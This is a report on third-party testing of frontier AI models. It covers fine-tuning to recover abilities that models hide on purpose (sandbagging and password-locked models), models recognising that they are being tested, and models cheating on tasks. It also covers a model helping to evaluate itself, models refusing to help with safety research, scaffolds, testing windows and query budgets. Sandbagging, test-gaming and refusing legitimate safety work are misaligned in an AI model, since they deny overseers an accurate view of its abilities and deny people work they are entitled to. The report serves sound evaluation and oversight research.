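The government institute in the opening example missed the water-plant skill because its testers had only a chat window. They could see how the model answered questions, but not what it could do with a terminal, a browser and a program that keeps it working for hours, or after further training for the job. A capable attacker may have these tools and the ability to train the model, so testers who want to estimate the most a model can do need them too.

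### What testers do with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of data. A tester collects examples of a task done well, such as transcripts of a stronger model solving it, and trains a copy of the model on them. The tester then gives the original and the tuned copy the same new tasks and compares their scores. If good examples are hard to find but answers are easy to judge, the tester can instead reward the model for good answers.

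Fine-tuning access matters most in three cases:

- Open weights. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, so a test of the original covers only some of what people will use.
- Products that customers can tune. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.
- Models that may be underperforming on purpose. Training on correct answers may bring out an ability that the model doesn't show when asked.

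### Recovering a hidden ability

Testers cannot easily check whether fine-tuning brings out a model's hidden abilities, because they do not know how capable the model really is. Researchers therefore build "password-locked" models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure a model's full ability, then test whether fine-tuning can recover it without the password.

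Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to elicit hidden capabilities, even when the examples came from a narrow field. Rewarding good answers also often worked, but somewhat less reliably.

Later results are more mixed. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then tried to undo this by either adding five worked examples to the prompt or training on correct answers with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

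| Model | Prompted to underperform | With five worked examples | After fine-tuning (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 74% |

Fine-tuning helped every model, while worked examples helped one model enormously and made another worse. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs, by 19 points either side of the average when the researchers trained all of Qwen's weights instead of using LoRA. A tester who trains once and sees no gain may just have been unlucky.

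Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four models with underperformance built into their weights, which Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues had made for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). The order reversed on the two password-locked models, where worked examples brought scores to 58% and 51% but LoRA fine-tuning reached only 39% and 21%. On the other two, whose ability had been suppressed by circuit-breaking, fine-tuning did better than worked examples, though on one of them neither got past 34%. A new technique from Niyigaba and colleagues, which adjusts the parts of the model whose activity changes most during underperformance, did better on three of the four models. It needs access to the model's internals, and only its inventors have reported results.

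Training on a single example worked on both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, but the method favoured high scores because the researchers kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test. The example also had to come from the task being tested. Training on other tasks helped with a model that underperformed broadly, but not reliably with one that underperformed only on hacking exercises. Training the models not to refuse didn't help, because they weren't refusing, so a helpful-only variant may still hide an ability.

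Some of the gains in that experiment were newly learned skills. In one test, the models played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most models could win nearly every time by repeating the moves from that game. On the hacking exercises, training raised the sandbagger's score by about 36 points, compared with 13 for the password.

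If a model's weights are public, attackers can fine-tune it too, so the estimate of its capabilities should include any skill that takes an afternoon to add. For any model, it makes sense to try several prompts and training runs and report all the results.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

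The researchers first trained the model not to refuse requests, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further for biology, with a web browser, and for hacking, with a terminal and 264 practice challenges.

Biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused everything, while the tuned version beat the human expert baseline. But the tuned version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its High danger level.

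Attempting to remove refusals barely changed hacking scores because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and giving up on promising approaches. Three other methods each improved results by no more than four percentage points.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, and they hadn't given the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data.

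### Why outsiders reviewed the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method instead of repeating the experiments, which it said needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. An outside attempt with weaker methods would probably have scored lower and revealed little about the worst case.

The review took several weeks. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, non-public details of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier test on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

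OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind experts. It also wrote a new test of that skill using procedures that aren't available online, tried a stronger scaffold for hacking, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It declined to use the stronger scaffold on every test because it expected little gain.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what an attacker could do with more resources than Wallace and colleagues had assumed. When METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore judge whether the tests were sensible,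 but not whether the thresholds were.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

A review of this kind is good at catching missing experiments and flawed tests but much worse at finding surprises, because the reviewers see only what the developer ran and chose to share. SecureBio partly filled this gap by running its own tests on a tuned version of gpt-oss, which generally did better than an untuned DeepSeek R1 but worse than o3. When training is too expensive to repeat, it is probably best for the developer to train the variant, some outsiders to criticise the method, and others to test the result directly.

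### One model, several scaffolds

The scaffold can matter as much as the training, and it is much easier to change. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five unchanged models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the simplest, a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out.

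On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simplest scaffold and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores leave out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures narrows the gap from 28 points to 14. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than the structure.

No scaffold was best for every model. The choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6 points on the harder tasks. On the easier tasks, planning first cut the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score to 23%, about half its best result. Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for stronger models, but on the harder tasks Opus was the most sensitive of the three Claude models. Testers therefore can't assume that a scaffold tuned for last year's model will suit this year's model.

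Products can also have better scaffolds than standard tests do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with the standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Testers who used only the standard scaffold would have underestimated what customers could already do.

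A simple scaffold can work well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares two scaffolds for Opus 4.5 on software tasks. A scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, and a far more complex one scored 77.6%. Small teams can therefore try more than one.

### METR and the Codex guide

An outside tester may not know how to set up the developer's scaffold properly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Many customers program with OpenAI's models through Codex, so a guide like this lets outsiders test something close to the product without working out the settings themselves.

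METR doesn't say how it used the guide. The cheating rate it published came from its own scaffold, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use. METR has run many earlier models in the same loop, so it can compare them with Sol. But the newest model may not perform at its best in a familiar scaffold.

The choice of scaffold may also affect how often a model cheats, which METR believes can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in that loop, but its rate in Codex could be higher or lower. Running a sample of the tasks in both scaffolds would have shown how much the results depended on the scaffold.

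### Tools that users have, and tools they will build

Testers should have at least the tools that users will have at release. If users will get a browser, a terminal, memory between sessions and the ability to run several agents at once, a test without them measures a weaker system than the one released. An organiser can reasonably ask the developer for a list of these tools before agreeing to the scope.

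Testing for tools that don't exist yet is harder. Users with API access can build their own scaffolds, and they have much more time to do so than testers. Testers can estimate how much room for improvement is left, even though they can't predict what users will build.

Testers can give a model help that a better scaffold might provide. OpenAI ran gpt-oss through simulated attacks on computer networks in three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. No model it tested completed any of the attacks unaided. If a model fails alone but succeeds with a rough plan, it may need only a better planner or a human partner to become dangerous.

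Another way is to measure how quickly scores rise with extra effort. In an invented example, a developer's warning level is 60% and a model scores 40% with the product's scaffold. After a month of work on a better scaffold, testers get 52%. The model is still below the warning level, but one month of work has closed more than half of the gap, and outsiders will have years to improve their own scaffolds. The developer would be wise to treat the model as if it had already reached 60%. If the month of work had added only one point, the original score would be much more reassuring.

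### Signs of under-elicitation

Readers of a test report can look for four signs that testers may not have brought out a model's full ability.

| Sign | What it can hide | What a better report includes |
|---|---|---|
| Only a default scaffold | Skill that appears with better planning or checking, as with Opus 4.7 on GAIA | Results from at least one other scaffold, and from the product's own |
| One prompt format | Skill that depends on how the tester presents the task | Several formats, with the result for each |
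| No re-runs of failed attempts | Skill that shows up occasionally, and failures caused by crashes | The number of attempts per task, and how the testers counted crashes |
| No tuned variant | Skill that the model hides or that someone could easily restore | Results after several training runs, or a reason for leaving them out |

Prompt format can affect test results in ways testers would not expect. One of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models did badly on hacking exercises when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces, and well when they were indented by two. The researchers built that trigger on purpose, but ordinary models also responded unpredictably to prompts, and some improved after instructions unrelated to the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) suggests that results on safety tests may also depend on format, and notes that no major standard requires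 testers to run the same evaluation in paired formats.

Re-runs matter most for attackers who can fail unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attack on a live system would probably attract attention long before the last one.

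These signs are reasons to doubt a low score. They matter much less for a high score, because a model that exceeds the warning level with a poor scaffold would probably exceed it with a better one too. A report also shouldn't lose credibility merely for including a candid account of its faults. The gpt-oss study tried several scaffolds, repeated its hacking tests many times, used tuned variants, and listed its own weaknesses. It deserves much more confidence than a report that gives a single low score and doesn't describe the scaffold, even if that report lists fewer faults.

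## How long the testing window should be

The testing window is the period during which testers have access to the model. Outside testers often have very little time to train a variant, try a second scaffold and re-run failed attempts. Since 2024, developers and evaluation organisations have disclosed windows ranging from three working days to more than five weeks. Testers can't spend all of that time attacking the model, so a shorter window damages some parts of the work far more than others.

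### The stages of a window

The table shows an invented calendar for testing a new model's hacking skill and the safeguards around it.

| Stage | What happens | Days out of 20 | Days out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access set-up | Testers get logins, connect their software and check that they have the right checkpoint and settings | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting tests | Testers adjust old tests and scaffolds to the new model and write new ones | 4 | ½ |
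| Running tests | The model attempts the tasks, and experts attack the safeguards | 5 | 2½ |
| Checking odd results | Testers read transcripts, find faults and repeat the affected runs | 3 | ½ |
| Reporting | Testers write up their findings and go through them with the developer | 1 | ½ |
| Fixing | The developer changes the model or the safeguards | 3 | 0 |
| Re-testing | Testers repeat the attacks that worked and try new ones | 2 | 0 |

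The five-day team still runs its tests for half as long as the 20-day team, so the two reports may contain a similar number of scores. The shorter window mostly cuts the work that makes scores trustworthy. Suppose the model solves 14 of 40 hacking tasks (35%), and the developer's warning level is 40%. The 20-day team reads the transcripts of the failures and finds that the terminal crashed during six of them. It repeats those six, the model solves four, and the score rises to 45% (18 of 40). The five-day team probably reports 35%, which is below the warning level.

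Teams short of time may also rely on the model they are testing to help evaluate itself. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use that role to influence its own assessment. Anthropic doesn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An outside team with five days would also be tempted to rely on the model in this way.

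Fixing and re-testing disappear from the five-day calendar altogether. Customers then get either the flaw or a repair that no outsider has checked.

A short window matters less when testers are trying to find a flaw than when they are trying to rule one out. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so five days would have been plenty. If AISI had found nothing in that time, readers would have learned much less.

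### Where the 20-day benchmark comes from

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign it to give both their own teams and independent outside evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate window for most systemic risks and most testing methods. The systemic risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

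The 20-day figure is an example, not a fixed minimum. The right length depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A developer could defend ten days for a test that evaluators have run many times, and an evaluator could argue that 20 is too few for a new one. The Code is voluntary, but developers have a strong incentive to sign it because, as CSET points out, EU regulators will assume that those who follow it are complying with the AI Act.

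The Code's list of stages ends with analysis, so the 20 days may not include time for fixing and re-testing. In the invented calendar, set-up, adapting, running and checking take only 14 of the 20 days, and the other three stages take six. An organiser who wants 20 days for those first four stages, without shortening the others, needs 26 working days, or just over five weeks. A developer with no evaluator lined up needs longer, because the Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

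AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, uses the same number. Transluce's launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. The standard, as quoted by miclchen, calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the Code's "most" and leaves room for shorter tests of minor updates.

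Evaluators have an interest in longer windows, but they also know how long the work takes. The Code gives no calculation behind its figure, which is best read as an informed convention. The calendar above suggests that it isn't excessive.

### Disclosed windows

Most of the entries below come from miclchen's AI-researched compilation. Anthropic's system card confirms UK AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6.

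| Model and launch | Tester | Disclosed time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to one earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the reported work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Evaluation work |
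| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Evaluation work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Time to evaluate before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluation work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
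| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | First to last day of testing |

Few developers disclose anything like this. miclchen's list has entries from only three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and Google's single entry is for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outsiders had for "a number of weeks" in 2024. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compares eight developers, of which only three reported the longest continuous pre-release access for any outside tester. It was more than two and up to three weeks for OpenAI, more than three and up to five for Google DeepMind, and more than five for xAI. The entries for Anthropic and Z.ai describe outside testing but give no length.

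xAI's window, at more than 25 working days, is the only one that clearly passes the 20-day benchmark. Google's could fall on either side of it. But both are the companies' own figures for their longest engagement, and neither company named its evaluators, so nobody outside can ask a tester whether the figure is right or what the time was like.

The compilation ends with GPT-5.5, so it has no testing windows for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The engagement lengths known from later in 2026 are mostly for work not scheduled around model launches, such as METR's 11 weeks on Anthropic's research and the four months Apollo has agreed to spend inside OpenAI.

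### Access dates, working days and hours of use

Several of the figures in the table can't be compared directly, because a week can mean at least three things.

Access dates nearly always overstate the time for testing. They run from the first login to the last, or to the launch if nobody says when access ended. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before the launch, which appears to satisfy the Code. But METR described only three weeks of evaluation, and whether it kept access until the launch isn't public.

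SecureBio's eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays, one of which was Good Friday. The two accounts of o3's testing window agree if OpenAI's 15 days were working days, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If the 15 days were calendar days, the accounts differ by almost a week.

Hours of use measure how long people or software spent testing the model, which can be a small part of the window. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it red teaming. Rate limits and broken logins also reduce the hours of use without changing the window's dates.

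More staff can make up for some lost days. Ten people working four days put in as many hours as two people working 20 days. But extra staff can't check a result before the run has finished or re-test a repair that the developer hasn't made. A useful report would therefore give the first and last dates of access, the number of days worked and the hours of expert time.

### Are windows shrinking?

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also complained of sharing a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they couldn't finish large tests in the time they had.

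The disclosed testing windows don't show a steady decline up to April 2026. The fairest comparison is between windows with the same tester and developer. METR's windows with OpenAI rose from six or seven days to three weeks in 2025, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's windows with Anthropic went from less than a week to eight days and then to three working days, but three windows are too few to establish a trend. CAISI had a week with each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

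Older cases can make the decline look much steeper than it is. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and red teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before it launched. In both cases, individual experts explored unfinished checkpoints over a long period, which is different from an organisation running a set of measurements on a near-final model.

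The testers may still be right. They were describing mid-2026, which the compilation doesn't reach, and they know about unpublished windows. They have an interest in asking for more time, but also a reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to keep good relations with them. He attributed short windows and limited access to this dependence. Testers who would lose future access by refusing a bad offer will probably accept three days.

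A testing window of fixed length becomes less adequate as models improve, so three weeks would have given testers less certainty about GPT-5.6 Sol than about o3. Agents can now work on a single task for many hours, so each attempt takes longer to run. Models also cheat more and recognise tests more often, as Chan noted, so testers have to read more transcripts before they can trust a score.

### The case for short windows

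The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessment as a complement to the work of internal teams, which assess both the model's abilities and its safeguards. It calls for outside work to be "fit-for-purpose" and done "where appropriate". On this view, an outsider can reasonably spend a few days confirming the most important claims, provided they can see how the internal team did its tests. But this works badly for dangers the internal team didn't think of, because those take time to find.

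Developers also have launch dates, and each extra week of testing may cost them sales or let a competitor get ahead. They can often avoid this by starting the window earlier instead of launching later. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", which sounds more like a scheduling problem than a judgement about how much testing the model needed.

Starting earlier makes checkpoint drift more likely, but a short re-test of the release candidate deals with most of that.

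The best argument for short windows is that some testers return repeatedly with tools that already work. UK AISI had tested earlier Claude models for sabotage of safety research, so it could compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in three working days. It found no sabotage, and Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two older models. A team that had to design the test scenarios first could not have done this in three days.

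### Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had the same model before launch and declined to give any formal assessment. Its first checkpoint arrived on a Saturday, 12 days before the launch, which left eight weekdays. miclchen reports that Apollo said its actual testing window was shorter than the time between the checkpoint's arrival and the launch.

Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model often said that it might be in a test, so it could have behaved well either because it was well aligned or because it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo thought that developing experiments to tell these apart would take significant time. Anthropic explained why there was no verdict in a summary co-written with Apollo.

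Apollo's decision seems right. If it had reported only that it saw no egregious misalignment, many readers would have concluded that the model was safe. UK AISI's decision to report was also reasonable, since it asked a narrower question and listed what it hadn't covered, including every danger other than sabotage of safety research. UK AISI also encountered test awareness. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time. The model could often recognise a test without saying so, which makes UK AISI's finding of no sabotage weaker than it first appears.

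More time might not have been enough for Apollo. Nobody has a reliable way to build scenarios that a capable model takes for real life, and Apollo later saw frequent signs of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra. But a few days was too short for Apollo even to try. The decision also had no consequences for Anthropic, which put the model on sale without Apollo's assessment. A developer that wants such an assessment to count has to treat "we need more time" as a result that can delay the launch.

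### Choosing a length

According to AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time, computing power and access to first work out which results would matter to a decision. A developer deciding whether to add a classifier needs different evidence from one deciding whether to release model weights, which it can't recall afterward.

For a minor update, five working days are probably enough for a familiar tester who prepares beforehand. In the invented calendar, set-up and adapting take a day and a half of the five. If the testers instead connect their software and adjust their tests on the developer's previous model before the window opens, they could spend three days running tests and a day and a half checking odd results. Any re-test would need extra days.

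A large jump in a model's ability justifies the full 20 working days, plus about a week for repairs and re-testing. The window should start early enough that the developer can fix a serious problem found on the last day without delaying the launch. Even 20 days may be too short for questions that need new methods, such as how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. For these, it makes more sense to give evaluators months of access that isn't tied to a launch.

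The agreement for a testing window of any length should state when the window starts and what extends it. A sensible rule is to start the window when testers confirm that they have the right model in the right configuration, and to add a day for every day lost to a fault on the developer's side. Without such a rule, a tester whose login fails for two days of a five-day window has only three days to test, and the developer may still report a week of testing in the system card.

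## Query, token and expert-hour budgets

A long testing window doesn't help much if testers can send only a few hundred queries a day. An engagement's budget covers the queries testers may send, the tokens an agent may use on each attempt, and the expert hours someone will pay for. This budget limits how rare a failure testers can expect to find and how much evidence a clean result provides.

### Finding a rare failure

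If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent queries all fail to produce one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, 3,000 queries have only a 26% chance of finding a failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 queries.

Testers who see no failures in *n* queries can still put an upper bound on the failure rate *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were larger than this, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a failure. After 3,000 queries without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

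Rate limits determine how many hours these queries take. Suppose four testers share one login, as some testers told Axios they have to, and the login allows 20 queries a minute. Each tester can then send 300 an hour. The last column assumes that customers will send ten million such requests a day.

| Queries sent | Chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper bound if none fails | Time for one tester | Failures a day at the upper bound |
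|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 1 in 100 | 1 hour | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 hours | 1,000 |

The 100 hours in the last row are more than four days of running software continuously. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would require 30 million queries without a failure, and sending them through the login would take almost three years.

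Testers who share a limit can get more from it by pooling their results. If four organisations each send 30,000 queries of the same kind and find no failures, each can claim a bound of only 1 in 10,000 on its own. Their pooled 120,000 queries support a bound of 1 in 40,000.

It is pessimistic to assume that all ten million daily queries are dangerous, since most customers never ask for anything dangerous. If only one query in 10,000 is dangerous, the model gets 1,000 dangerous queries a day, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about one failure every ten days. An organiser should therefore ask the developer how often each kind of request arrives before deciding how many queries are enough.

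### When queries aren't independent

The formula treats queries as independent, but repeated attempts at the same prompt are correlated. Suppose one wording in 100 makes the model fail 1% of the time and the other 99 never cause a failure. The average failure rate is again 1 in 10,000, but the result of a 3,000-query test now depends on how the testers divide the queries among wordings.

| How the testers spend 3,000 queries | Chance of finding a failure |
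|---|---|
| 3,000 wordings, once each | 26% |
| 30 wordings, 100 times each | 17% |
| One wording, 3,000 times | 1% |

Real models can vary much more than this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used an AI model to reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways each. The rewording sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

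Asking each question only once is also misleading. When Angell and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 313 harmful questions once each, both answered 1.6% harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each question, Llama had answered 74.0% harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%. It seems best to spread the first queries over many wordings, then repeat those the model seems to resist least.

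Deliberate attackers violate the assumption more thoroughly, because they learn from each refusal. An expert might send 500 queries that all fail, which by the formula suggests a success rate below 0.6%, and then find a universal jailbreak that works nearly every time. The bound applies only to further queries like those already sent.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of a few hundred queries to try to predict failures among tens of thousands. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful. The highest of these probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

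The regularity is that the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability of a harmful answer follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could use this forecast to act on a weakness that a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed.

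Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler statistical method forecast too low 72% of the time.

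Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities, but it excludes the same answer in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

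The largest simulated deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, and the queries in both came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. Forecasting can get more information from a query budget, but it doesn't replace experts who look for new attacks.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the difference. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method matched plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It needs the model's weights, so for closed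 models it is mainly useful to the developer. They tested it only on small open models that answered single questions without reasoning first.

OpenAI forecasts how often ordinary users will get answers that break its rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol write a new final reply to each. It predicted that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would violate its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer behaviour. That is accurate enough to catch a general decline in a new model's conduct, but past conversations are a poor guide to what determined attackers will try.

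### Ten attempts at a long task

An agent may work on a single task for hours, so testers often get ten attempts instead of thousands. Ten per task was the default in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A score based on ten attempts is very imprecise. If a model succeeds once, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%. If it never succeeds, the upper bound is 26%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 30%, because it is slightly too cautious for small numbers.)

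Three accounts of UK AISI's tests give different counts for GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Account | GPT-5.5's successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, April 2026 | 1 in 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| The Decoder, a news site | 2 in 10 | 3% to 56% |
| UK AISI's post, May 2026 | 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |

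Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder indicates that the count would change, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the source of the last figure, doesn't explain the difference. The institute does explain a similar change for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which went from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 on the same range after the institute received a newer checkpoint. It made no such statement about GPT-5.5.

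Chance could easily account for the difference. If the institute ran two separate sets of ten attempts and the model's ability didn't change, four total successes would split three to one or more unevenly about 58% of the time. A later checkpoint, different settings or a re-run of spoiled attempts could also explain the difference, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-5.5 became three times as capable between April and May. Recording the checkpoint, token limit and dates beside each count would have prevented the confusion.

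Even one success in ten attempts can matter a lot, because an attacker may be able to try again. If the true success rate is 10%, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. UK AISI took GPT-5.5's single success as a possible sign that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once inside. That seems fair, since even a rare success shows that the model can do the task.

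Repeated attempts at a long task aren't independent. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard for it, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time. The measured figure was 90.5%, so some tasks were probably almost always too hard for the model. Extra attempts at those tasks reveal little, so the budget would be better used on a more varied set of tasks.

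A low success rate is also less reassuring as retries get cheaper. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.5's average success rate on a set of long hacking tasks was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4, while the average cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore get nearly three times as many successes from the newer model.

### Token limits

Testers usually also cap the tokens an agent may use on each attempt, so that a stuck agent doesn't run forever. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens on its shorter tasks and 100 million on its ranges, and scores were still rising when the model reached these limits. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and someone who can pay for more tokens should expect better results.

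The institute sometimes sets a much lower cap so that it can compare models over time. For this purpose, it allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. But the cap also understates ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt despite the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed it. Recent models gain the most from higher limits, so a fixed cap also understates progress.

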